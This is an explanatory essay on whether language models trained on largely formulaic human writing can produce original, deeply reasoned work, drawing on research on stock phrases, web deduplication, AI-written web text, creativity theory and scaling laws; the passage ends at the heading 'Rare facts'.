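# Can language models trained on mostly formulaic human text produce original work and deep reasoning?

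## The claim, and what "creative" and "deep" mean

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build them by having a program guess the next word in an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, and adjusting the program slightly after each guess. Much of that writing is repetitive, such as form letters, homework essays, press releases and match reports. Some observers conclude that a program trained this way will learn the standard patterns and little else. They expect original or careful thought to be as rare in what it writes as in what it learned from, or rarer.

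### How developers make a language model

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should go to "Paris", while after "My favourite colour is", it should be spread over a dozen colours.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developers run the model over the text collection, and at each position a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents and not much else. When given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because the text also contains many lists of questions.

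Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* lists the methods now used in post-training, which makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to learn by prediction, but from a smaller set of exemplary answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect what human raters like, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests.

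Sampling happens when someone uses the trained model. The program draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. Most systems have a setting that makes the draw favor more likely tokens.

The worry about formulaic text mainly concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can reward outputs that no person wrote, so it might restore what pretraining loses. Training on raters' preferences and sampling that favors likely outputs might make the loss worse.

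### Babbling and skimming

The economist Robin Hanson made half of the argument in a blog post, *Better Babblers*, before any language model could write a passable page. Knowing how to write, he suggested, is knowing which words go with which, and one can sort that knowledge by how many words it takes in at once. Order one is the bare frequency of single words. Order two is what tends to follow a given word: after "strong", "coffee" is a good bet, and after "powerful" it is a poor one. Order three looks at the two words before. If a collection contains "cup of" 1,000 times, and "tea" comes next in 400 of them, the order-three estimate for "tea" is 400/1,000, or 0.4. A writer can weigh the recommendations of the different orders against one another, most simply as a weighted average:

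P(next word) ≈ a × (its overall frequency) + b × (its frequency after the last word) + c × (its frequency after the last two words), where a + b + c = 1.

Counting works only for short word sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences and about 10^47 ten-word sequences, and any library contains at most a tiny fraction of the ten-word ones.

When a cup falls off a table in a story, the low-order guess is that it broke. But if the story mentioned forty pages earlier that the cup is made of steel, the right word is "bounced" or "clanged", and finding it takes a memory of the earlier page and some idea of how steel behaves. Hanson calls this "deep" knowledge. It also shows up as a correlation between words, but one of such high order that counting short runs of words won't reveal it.

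Hanson thinks much human talk never needs deep reasoning. After eighteen years as a professor, he thought the median student learned which words go together and which combinations sound good. He also thought most students got exam questions wrong when the right answer differed from the one those associations suggested. He called this kind of talk "babbling", and included polite conversation, inspirational TED talks and pundits discussing subjects they don't understand. He said babbling has meaning, but an ignorant audience thinks it shows more understanding than it does. His evidence is his experience of grading and his impressions of how people talk, and he gives no counts.

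Hanson expected machines to get better at babbling, starting with weak student essays, and people to move to styles that machines could not produce. But he set no limit on how far machines could improve. In his scheme deep knowledge is still correlation, so how much of it a machine can learn depends on how high an order of correlations its method and amount of data allow it to learn.

Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) applied Hanson's idea to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. Constantin looked at the samples OpenAI had published, which the company admitted it had picked for quality. They all looked normal to her when she skimmed them, and a homework assignment on the Civil War read like the work of a real C student. When she read carefully, she found contradictions. A press release gave newly discovered unicorns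 a distinctive horn and, one sentence later, four horns. In a Tolkien pastiche, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. A few of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when they tried. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in writing) against people "on autopilot".

Constantin's evidence is a collection of anecdotes, and she said she would like to see someone measure the effect. A reader who replied to her post suggested instead that people who skim correct errors without noticing, as when they overlook a doubled "the", and so supply the meaning that the program left out. Both explanations predict that skimming hides errors, but only Constantin's implies that people produce much of their own talk on autopilot.

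Constantin thought that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition, but that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that generate and compare several answers before replying have since become mainstream. The models of 2026 can keep a long story consistent, follow an argument and catch other people's mistakes, so her GPT-2 samples no longer describe the technology. Her explanation, which people repeat, could still hold in a weaker form.

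### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Most human text is formulaic.
2. Training favours what is frequent.
3. Text records the results of thinking and leaves out the thinking.
4. A model cannot go beyond its training data.

These premises can fail separately, and they support conclusions of different strength. If the first two hold, original work will be uncommon in a model's output. The fourth is needed to conclude that original work is impossible, and people who argue for the weaker conclusion often end up asserting the stronger one.

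"Formulaic" can refer to stock wording, structure or ideas. A bank's reminder letter has all three. A good sonnet has a stock structure but little else that is stock. A mathematics paper may announce a new theorem in phrases that thousands of papers share. So a high count of repeated phrases, the easiest thing to measure, does not by itself show that the ideas are stale.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) supports the premise about frequency. It argues that models reflect the statistics of data in which dominant languages, cultures and ideologies are over-represented, and that next-token prediction has a "centralizing tendency". But the word "favours" is ambiguous. If one writer in ten thousand would take a thought in a certain strange direction, a model has lost something only if it gives that direction less than a one in ten thousand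 chance.

The psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak has given an unusually well-documented example of the thinking that a finished text leaves out. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) describes how he spent three and a half months writing an eighteen-line poem called "The Sifter". He had the theme within minutes, from a deathbed speech in a television series, two months after his house had burned down. Then he got stuck. He began in the first person and later brought in a "you". He collected names for roles in life (dreamer, schemer, weaver, welder, drifter) and dropped nearly all of them, including "drifter", which was too obvious a rhyme for "sifter". A patch of sea grass off a Swedish island eventually gave him the idea of alternating two verse forms, and a rhyming dictionary gave him "flake", which led to the image of last year's first snowflake. The poem doesn't show any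 of this process. A program that learned from the poem alone would get only the eighteen finished lines, which look as if they were written in order. But Holyoak published his account in a journal, so the premise that texts leave out the thinking behind them has exceptions, and it matters how many there are.

The idea that a machine cannot go beyond what people put into it is much older than language models. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", a remark quoted at the start of The Marginalian's essay on creativity, *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition* (2026). The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) answered the popular form of this objection in *Computer Models of Creativity*. She granted that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but argued that programmers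 cannot foresee everything a program enables, or there would be no bugs. The artist Harold Cohen considered his painting program, AARON, a better colourist than himself, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned to beat Samuel. These examples show that a program can outdo its programmer. They are weaker evidence against the newer claim that a language model is limited by the writing of millions of people. Samuel's program could also use the rules of checkers to determine who had won, and there are no such rules for judging an essay.

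Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gave the premise its modern form in 2025. In *The Einstein AI model*, he wrote that language models mostly do "manifold filling", meaning that they fill the gaps between things people already know. He argued partly from his own life: he had been a straight-A student but, to his shock, became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. Copernicus, as he put it, went against his entire training dataset. Wolf also wrote that models had not yet produced any new knowledge, a remark that mathematical results in 2026 have made outdated. Even then, he expected a model to find an unusually elegant proof soon, but he did not think this would count because he was waiting for a machine that asks a question nobody has thought of.

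### Novelty, value and Boden's three kinds

Whether a proof should count as creative depends on what creativity means. Boden defined it as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, where "valuable" may mean useful, beautiful, interesting or simple, among other things. The definition has to include value because novelty alone is easy to achieve, since even a page of random letters is almost certainly new.

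Whether an idea is new depends on what it is compared with. Boden separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Her example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit, although Shakespeare had the idea first. A language model that produced the same line would deserve none, because *Macbeth* is surely in its training data. For a model, the counterpart of "new to the person" is absence from the training data. Such an idea may still be known to someone, as with a theorem that has sat unpublished in a mathematician's drawer for years.

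Boden also divided creativity into three kinds:

- Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system.
- Exploration finds new things inside an existing style, or "conceptual space", whose rules stay fixed. Someone who writes a new limerick is exploring, and so is a chemist who works out another molecule of a known type. Boden compared it to turning off the motorway onto a lane that was on the map all along.
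- Transformation changes the rules. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, and the whole of aromatic chemistry followed.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the scheme for language models. Combination changes where the parts of a solution come from, exploration changes the candidate solution but keeps the rules, and transformation changes the rules for which solutions are allowed.

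The line between exploring and transforming is blurry, as Boden admitted, since any change to a style makes something new possible. The distinction still explains a good deal of the disagreement about machines. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes this "move 37" as exploration, and relativity theory and non-Euclidean geometry as transformation. Wolf said much the same when he compared move 37 to a top student's answer to a question posed by the rules of Go, and said the equivalent of Einstein would be to invent Go. Transformation is a very high bar. Boden estimated that the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, including most of what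 Mozart did, so a model that only explored well would be doing the same kind of work as most of them.

In 2009 Boden expected combination, the easiest kind of creativity for people, to be the hardest for computers. Any program can pair up ideas endlessly, but choosing the pairs worth keeping takes a vast store of everyday and cultural knowledge, which no program had then. Pretraining on human text supplies such a store, so this obstacle is now much smaller.

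Some critics now doubt that the scheme fits machines. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden built it around human creators, for whom transformation is rare and takes effort, and that AI's fast, high-volume output might be real transformation or might be combination at enormous scale. The paper doesn't test this argument. More pointedly, it claims that academics like Boden's terms because they make AI sound like mere search, and therefore not really creative, and therefore safe. That would be a misuse of the terms, since Boden thought computers could model all three kinds of creativity.

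### Deep processing

"Deep" is harder to define, because in people deep thinking comes with a feeling of effort. Constantin's *distinctions in types of thought* (2017), written before GPT-2, contrasts a fluent speaker, who notices a grammatical error automatically, with a beginner, who has to hunt for it. It also separates effort from focus, since a pianist playing a familiar piece is intensely focused without exerting much effort. Constantin guessed that neural networks do the effortless kind of thinking, because they excelled at what people do without trying. She acknowledged that it may be an open question what trying hard means computationally.

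Deep processing is easier to test by what it does than by effort, which nobody can observe in a program. It goes in several steps, sets subgoals, checks its results and abandons attempts that fail. Someone who remembers that 37 × 24 is 888 is using recall. Someone else might work out 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148, add them, and divide 888 by 24 to check that the result is 37, which is deep processing on a very small scale. Both people write "888", so a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which method was used.

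### What it means to reproduce rare work

People who doubt that a language model can reproduce the best human work may have any of three abilities in mind. One is imitating the work's surface style, as GPT-2 could already do with Tolkien. Another is carrying out the kind of thinking that produced the work, including the false starts and the judgement about what to throw away. The third is producing new work that is equally good, by any method.

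In practice, originality and deep reasoning don't always occur together. AlphaGo found move 37 without thinking like a Go master, and careful thinking often leads to dull results, as Wolf said of his own doctoral research.

Holyoak's study mixes two of these questions. He gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, the same lines that had inspired him, and within seconds it wrote a coherent poem in regular metre and rhyme. Two expert poets, who did not know who had written which poem, found nuance in his and bland platitudes in the model's. Holyoak concludes that human and artificial creativity differ in the processes behind them. But the poets judged quality, and they compared only one pair of poems, one of which was by Holyoak, who designed the comparison. Their verdict is some evidence that the model's poem was worse, but it cannot show that this was because the model skipped the three and a half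 months.

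## How much of human writing is formulaic

Over decades of research, linguists have estimated that stock phrases make up anywhere from about a quarter to over four-fifths of English. Much of that variation comes from researchers counting different things. These estimates cover only wording, so the copying of whole web pages and the reuse of ideas in science have to be measured separately.

### Ready-made phrases

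English grammar allows "an extended time ago", but speakers say "a long time ago". In 1976 the linguist Dwight Bolinger attributed this to memory: people avoid the odd version because they have never heard it. He thought speakers remember a huge stock of "prefabs" and so don't have to build each sentence from scratch. Alison Wray (2013), in *Formulaic language*, dates the standard version of the idea to 1987, when John Sinclair set out two principles. Under the open-choice principle, a writer fills each place in a sentence with any word that grammar and sense allow. Under the idiom principle, the writer chooses a half-built phrase, such as "as far as I know", as a single unit. Sinclair thought people look for a ready phrase first and build word by word only when they must.

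In 2000 Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren took 19 extracts of 100 to 800 words and marked by hand the word combinations that native speakers favour over equally grammatical alternatives. These combinations made up 58.6% of the spoken text and 52.3% of the written text. A human reader catches phrases that a computer would miss, but the result depends on the reader's judgment, and the sample was small, at most about 15,000 words.

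Bengt Altenberg used a much looser rule in 1998. He took about half a million words of recorded British speech and counted every string of words that was repeated exactly. Over 80% of the words belonged to at least one such string. But this rule counts ordinary sequences like "and then the" along with set phrases like "as a matter of fact". The figure also depends on the size of the collection, because more short strings are repeated as text is added. In a trillion words, nearly every three-word string that makes sense would appear at least twice.

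Vilkaitė (2016), in *Formulaic language is not all the same*, avoided that problem by setting minimum rates. She worked with four million words of British English, split about equally between newspapers, academic prose, fiction and conversation, and counted four kinds of formula:

- Lexical bundles are fixed strings of three to nine words, such as "in terms of". A string of three or four words had to occur ten times per million words, and a longer one five times, in at least five different texts.
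- Collocations are pairs or triples such as "hard work" that occur together much more often than chance predicts.
- Phrasal verbs, such as "give up", came from a list of the 150 most common.
- Idiomatic phrases, whose meaning is not the sum of their words, came from two earlier lists with 554 entries between them.

Vilkaitė tested for collocations using mutual information, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a word pair's observed count and the count expected by chance. A pair needed a score of at least 3, which means the words had to appear together at least 2³ = 8 times as often as expected by chance. If "hard" were one word in 2,000 and "work" one in 1,000, they would appear side by side by chance once in two million words, or twice in this collection, so the pair would need at least 16 occurrences to qualify.

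The four kinds together covered 40.55% of the words. The shares for each type of text, in percent, were:

| Type of text | Lexical bundles | Other three kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 13.76 | 10.70 | 24.46 |
| Academic prose | 19.27 | 13.17 | 32.44 |
| Fiction | 25.75 | 9.85 | 35.60 |
| Conversation | 58.29 | 10.52 | 68.81 |

Almost all the difference between conversation and newspapers comes from the bundles. Vilkaitė attributes the high figure for conversation to time pressure, since people who must reply at once fall back on phrases like "I don't know what". About 31% of the text in the three written types combined is formulaic. That is well short of "most", although Vilkaitė notes that her lists leave out rarer idioms, clichés and proverbs, so the true share is somewhat higher.

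Newspapers surprisingly come last in Vilkaitė's count of fixed strings, even though match reports, for example, are much alike. Most of them cover the result, the scorers and the manager's reaction. But the names and numbers change each time, which breaks up the strings she counted. She suggests that newspapers may rely on expressions with open slots, which her method could not catch. Counting fixed phrases therefore doesn't show how formulaic a text's structure is. Stubbs (2003) likewise found that types of text differ in how they repeat themselves as well as in how much.

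Using the same criteria for bundles as Vilkaitė, Douglas Biber and colleagues had found that bundles covered about 30% of conversation, roughly half of her figure. She found that the treatment of contractions such as "don't" explained only about six percentage points of the difference, and she suspects that the two collections of speech differ.

Wray (2012), in *What Do We (Think We) Know About Formulaic Language?*, doubts that all these researchers are measuring the same thing, since nobody has established that formulaic language is a single phenomenon. For example, "at the end of" is very common and perfectly transparent, while "lock, stock and barrel" is rare and can't be understood word by word. Both feel ready-made, and people process both quickly, but a frequency count finds only the first. Some grammarians treat every sentence as an instance of some learned pattern. On that view, Wray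 remarks, perhaps everything people say is formulaic at one level or another. The premise that human text is mostly formulaic would then be true, but it would apply to sonnets as much as to form letters.

### Copied pages and school-book scores

Developers of language models care about a cruder kind of repetition, in which whole passages recur. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. About 3% of C4's pages were near-copies of other pages, as were almost 14% of the articles in a news collection. Many near-copies came from templates, such as airline advertisements that were almost identical except for the place names.

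The proportion can look far higher, depending on how a developer counts duplicates. Most large training collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly captures billions of web pages. In 2024, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face used 96 of its crawls to build FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies across all the crawls at once cut about 36 trillion tokens to about 4 trillion, while removing them within each crawl separately left about 20 trillion. Much of the difference comes from the same pages being captured in several years, which reflects how the archive works and is weak evidence of how people write.

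The team also trained small models on text from one early crawl and found that the pages that survived the strict removal made worse training material than the pages it had thrown out. The surviving pages contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Good pages get copied and captured repeatedly, while a jumble of keywords may exist in only one place, so being unique on the web is a poor sign of originality.

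Quality filters discard much more than duplicates. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset, the developers had Meta's Llama 3 model rate several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for their value in school teaching. They trained a small program to imitate the ratings and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. That left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

The score measures how much a page resembles good teaching material, so it does not prove that 91% of the web is formulaic rubbish. A clear explanation of photosynthesis gets a high score even if ten thousand equally clear ones exist. Holyoak's poem "The Sifter" would probably score badly because it teaches no school subject, and an unusual research argument might score badly because a schoolchild could not follow it. The filter does not check whether a page is original, and it catches false pages only when they look unlike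 textbooks. The 9% of pages it keeps may well be more conventional in their ideas than the pages it removes.

### Text that models wrote

The question is about human writing, but the web now also contains text written or edited by AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-writing detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that 24% of all crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

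That figure covers everything still online, including pages from long before ChatGPT, so the share of new text must be higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put it at roughly 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found about the same share among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, in a sample from July 2026, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date. The share is higher still for articles. The search-marketing firm Graphite analyzed 55,400 English articles and listicles and found that primarily AI-generated pieces had made up around half of new articles since early 2025, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

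These numbers are rough. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 10% of all English pages in July 2026, less than half the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated a month later, although both used the Open Pangram detector. Pew reported the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected the detector's results and covered all languages. The difference in language coverage cannot explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

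The AI share matters for two reasons. First, anyone who measures how repetitive the web is in 2026 measures text by both people and models, and may mistake the models' habits for people's. Pew found that constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled since 2023. Second, a new model trained on recent pages learns partly from the output of older models. If those models wrote in a narrower range than people do, the narrowing could build up with each generation.

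There is some evidence that AI-written texts resemble one another more than other texts do. Dolezal and colleagues had a program convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists in pairs. Texts that a detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another than the rest were. The similarity scores were 0.070 and 0.053, on a scale where identical texts score 1, so both groups were very varied. The comparison also did not control for subject matter. If people mostly use AI to write about products and travel, the texts would resemble one another even if each were well written. The researchers found no significant narrowing of writing style as AI text spread, but they had only 33 monthly samples, too few to rule out a modest effect.

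AI text is also more common on poorly connected sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. On the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages had AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, which include the sites of dog walkers and roofing firms. Developers who favour well-connected sites will therefore train their models on less AI text, and those who use crawls from before late 2022 will train on almost none.

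### How rare new combinations are in science

Science is a good place to look for stock ideas, because researchers are supposed to report something new and databases record what each paper is about. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015) tracked which chemicals were connected in more than six million papers in biomedicine and chemistry. More than 60% of the papers made no new connection. Those that did were more likely to become highly cited but also more likely to be ignored, and the researchers calculated that the extra reward did not make up for the extra risk. Scientists therefore have good career reasons to work on connections that are already known.

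In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues analyzed 17.9 million papers from all fields. They compared how often each pair of journals appears together in papers' reference lists with how often it would if citations were shuffled at random, and counted a pair as unusual if it appeared less often than in the shuffled version. The typical pair was unusual in only about 3% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s, but the most unusual tenth of a paper's pairs fell below chance in about 41%. As with stock phrases, the result depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses.

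Papers that combined a very ordinary set of references with a few unusual pairs were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited. Successful science often seems to be mostly formulaic with one unusual part, so sorting whole documents into formulaic and original is misleading.

Both studies use proxies for ideas. A paper can cite the usual journals and still prove a surprising theorem, and a pair of chemicals may be new only because nobody had a reason to combine them. The databases also record something closest to Boden's combinational creativity, and a change in the rules of a field would hardly show up in a count of pairs. Still, the results are consistent with what most scientists would say about their own journals, that most published work extends existing work.

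### Does stock wording mean stock thought?

In 1891, Georg Cantor used the ordinary mathematical vocabulary of his day to express a new idea, the diagonal argument, which shows that some infinite collections are larger than others. By contrast, Noam Chomsky offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in 1957 as a meaningless sentence that nobody was likely to have said before.

Ready-made phrases can make room for thought. Wray's timeline includes Albert Lord's study of epic singers, from ancient Greece to twentieth-century Yugoslavia, who relied on stock formulas to get through very long poems and could still be creative as they performed. It also includes Manfred Raupach's work on speakers of French, who used phrases like *je crois que* ("I believe that") to keep talking while they planned what came next. Wray compares choosing words to catching a bus. People decide where they want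 to go instead of boarding whichever bus comes most often, and in the same way they decide what to say before frequency has any influence on how they say it.

Wray reports a proposal by Elma Kerz and Florian Haas that the standard way of presenting facts in academic writing gradually shapes the research itself, because researchers learn to do the sort of work that fits the expected form. If they are right, stock wording and structure push people toward stock ideas, at least in some professions. The proposal is plausible, but Wray gives no measurement of the effect.

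People also judge thought by wording. In a study by Gruber that Wray cites, defendants who expressed regret in formulaic terms could come across as insincere in court. But a sincere defendant may use the same words as an insincere one, and a judge has little else to go on. Readers make the same sort of guess when they conclude from a paragraph's stock phrases that nobody thought about it.

The stock phrases in all these counts are short, and most longer strings of words occur only once. Even if a writer had only five reasonable choices for each word, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible strings of twenty words. A collection the size of FineWeb, with about 11 trillion words, contains at most 11 trillion such strings. If all the choices were equally likely, most of the strings in it would occur exactly once. Real choices are far from equally likely and some pages are copied, which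 makes repetition more common, but writers also often have more than five options, which makes it rarer.

Neither the repetition of short strings of words nor the uniqueness of long ones can show how much original thinking human writing contains. Even an email asking a plumber to come on Thursday because the cat has a vet's appointment may well be unique.

### A small share of a very large amount

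No one has measured what fraction of the web is both careful and original. Suppose it is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

15,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 15 billion tokens,

or about 11 billion words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words a day, and would need about 250 years to finish. If the true share were a hundred times smaller, the same reader would still have two and a half years of full-time reading.

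Even if most text is formulaic, a language model may still see more original writing than any person has ever read. People become original thinkers after reading far less, so it is hard to argue that the training data contains too little original writing.

The 15 billion tokens may be spread thinly. Divided evenly among 10,000 subjects, they would come to 1.5 million each, or roughly eleven books of 100,000 words. That is a fair amount on one subject, but a particular way of attacking a problem might appear in it only once or twice. The share then matters again, because in pretraining those one or two examples are outnumbered by thousands of ordinary ones that influence the same predictions.

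## What next-word training does with rare patterns

How much such a small minority of texts affects a model depends on what pretraining rewards, and pretraining has a single score to lower, which researchers call the loss. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all tokens before it).

The sum runs over every position t, and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits per token. A token given a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit, and one given a probability of 1/8 contributes 3. The loss would be infinite if the model gave a probability of zero to a token that then appeared.

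Take Hanson's "cup of" again, and suppose that "tea" follows in 40% of cases and "coffee" in the other 60%. A model that predicts exactly those shares pays 0.97 bits on average. A model that leans toward the favourite, with 90% for "coffee" and 10% for "tea", pays 1.42 bits. The same holds for any context. If q(x) is the true share of cases in which token x comes next, and p(x) is the model's prediction, the average cost is

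−Σ q(x) log p(x) = Σ q(x) log (1/q(x)) + Σ q(x) log (q(x)/p(x)).

The first sum measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when p(x) equals q(x) for every token. So a model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the true frequencies, without giving common continuations more than their share. If one writer in ten thousand would take a text in a strange direction, the model gives that direction a probability of one in ten thousand. Real models fall short of this optimum, especially on rare patterns.

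### Half of the prediction from 1% of the text

The optimum applies to each context separately, so a model with a low loss does not produce an average of all texts. Suppose that careful writing makes up 1% of a collection, and that a certain kind of opening is 100 times likelier in careful writing than elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a text with this opening is careful is

(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) = 1/1.99 ≈ 50%.

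The best prediction of the next word then gives about equal weight to what careful writers would put and what everyone else would. If a word comes next in 20% of the careful texts and 1% of the others, the model should give it a probability of about 10.5%. If the model ignored the opening and used the average for the whole collection, the probability would be 1.2%. One more passage with equally strong evidence would raise the weight on careful writers from 50% to 99%.

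This is why prompts have so much influence on a base model. A bare request for an essay about loyalty looks like a school assignment, so the most accurate continuation is a school essay. To get the rare kind of text, the user has to supply evidence that the text is of that kind, such as three pages from an unusual thinker's notebooks. After those pages, the other 99% of the collection has little effect on the prediction.

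A language model predicts each word from its own earlier output as well as the prompt. If careful writing has a 50% probability, about half of the samples will continue in the ordinary manner, and each ordinary sentence makes further ordinary sentences more likely. A good opening therefore makes careful writing more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Post-training can also narrow the range of continuations a prompt produces.

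### Why rare patterns come late

The example assumed a model that already knew how careful writers continue a text. Learning this lowers the training loss only slightly, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If knowing careful writers' habits saves half a bit per token on 1% of the text, the average loss falls by 0.005 bits. If predicting punctuation slightly better saves 0.02 bits on every token, the loss falls four times as much, so the model tends to learn that earlier. A model also has a limited number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a small model may use them up on common patterns.

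Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made a theory of this. They assumed that predicting text takes a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most used ones first. The frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most used quantum comes into play at a rate proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is some positive number. If every missing quantum costs the same whenever a text calls for it, a model that has learned the first n quanta still pays for all the rest:

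loss − lowest possible loss ∝ Σ k^−(α+1) for all k above n ≈ n^−α / α.

The theory was meant to explain why average loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and data grow, even though particular abilities can appear abruptly. In the theory, the smooth curve is the sum of a very large number of small jumps.

Either parameters or data can limit n. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many quanta. If each quantum needs at least τ examples, a model trained on D examples can learn only quanta that occur at a rate of τ/D or more, so ten times the data lets it learn quanta ten times as rare. Training on the same text again does not ease the data limit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the theory to cases where developers are running out of text, assumes that repeated passes create no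 new rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory by training a small network on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of a hundred 0s and 1s added up to an odd or an even number. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The network learned the subtasks one by one, each quite suddenly and roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

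They then measured α at about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of real language models, using the six smaller models they tested and leaving out the largest, which did not fit the curve. If the theory is right, halving the part of the loss that a larger model could still remove would take about 4,000 times as many parameters, and a model that had learned the million most used quanta would still lack the one it needed in about 30% of cases. Each rare pattern therefore reduces the loss only a little, but together they reduce it a lot, and larger models keep learning rarer ones.

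There is little direct evidence that real skills follow such a power law. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model by which parameters each one depended on, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put their method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so a fairly wide range of slopes would have agreed with the theory. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved gradually as models grew, which the theory can explain only if most tokens draw on many quanta at once. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

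### Later tests of the theory

The theory treats quanta as independent, but later work suggests that they are not. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the training of models from four families. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be an identical order). Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came near the end. In 54 of 76 cases, models reached that accuracy on the chained task no earlier than on its parts. The agreement between models dropped substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score, so the shared order depends on the definition of learning.

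If a rare kind of careful reasoning is mostly a chain of common steps, a model can learn most of it from common text, and how often it appears in the training text is a poor guide to when the model learns it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites related research in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

The training method can also make up for some of a pattern's rarity. Developers mostly use adaptive optimizers, which rescale each adjustment so that a weak signal can still produce a step of normal size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time, and proposes a "Domino" model in which skills are learned one after another at equal intervals. With an α of 0.083, the thousandth skill would take about 1,800 times as long as the first in the quantization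 model, and 1,000 times as long in the Domino model. The paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

A smooth loss curve is not enough to tell which of these theories is right. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data without assuming a list of skills. It uses only statistics of the language, such as how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. Its predictions match the measured curves, especially when the models can use more of the preceding text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the same kind of curve from how vocabulary grows as a text gets longer. In nearly all these accounts, rarer patterns take more data or larger models to learn. It is less certain whether models learn them suddenly, and in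 what order.

### Rare facts

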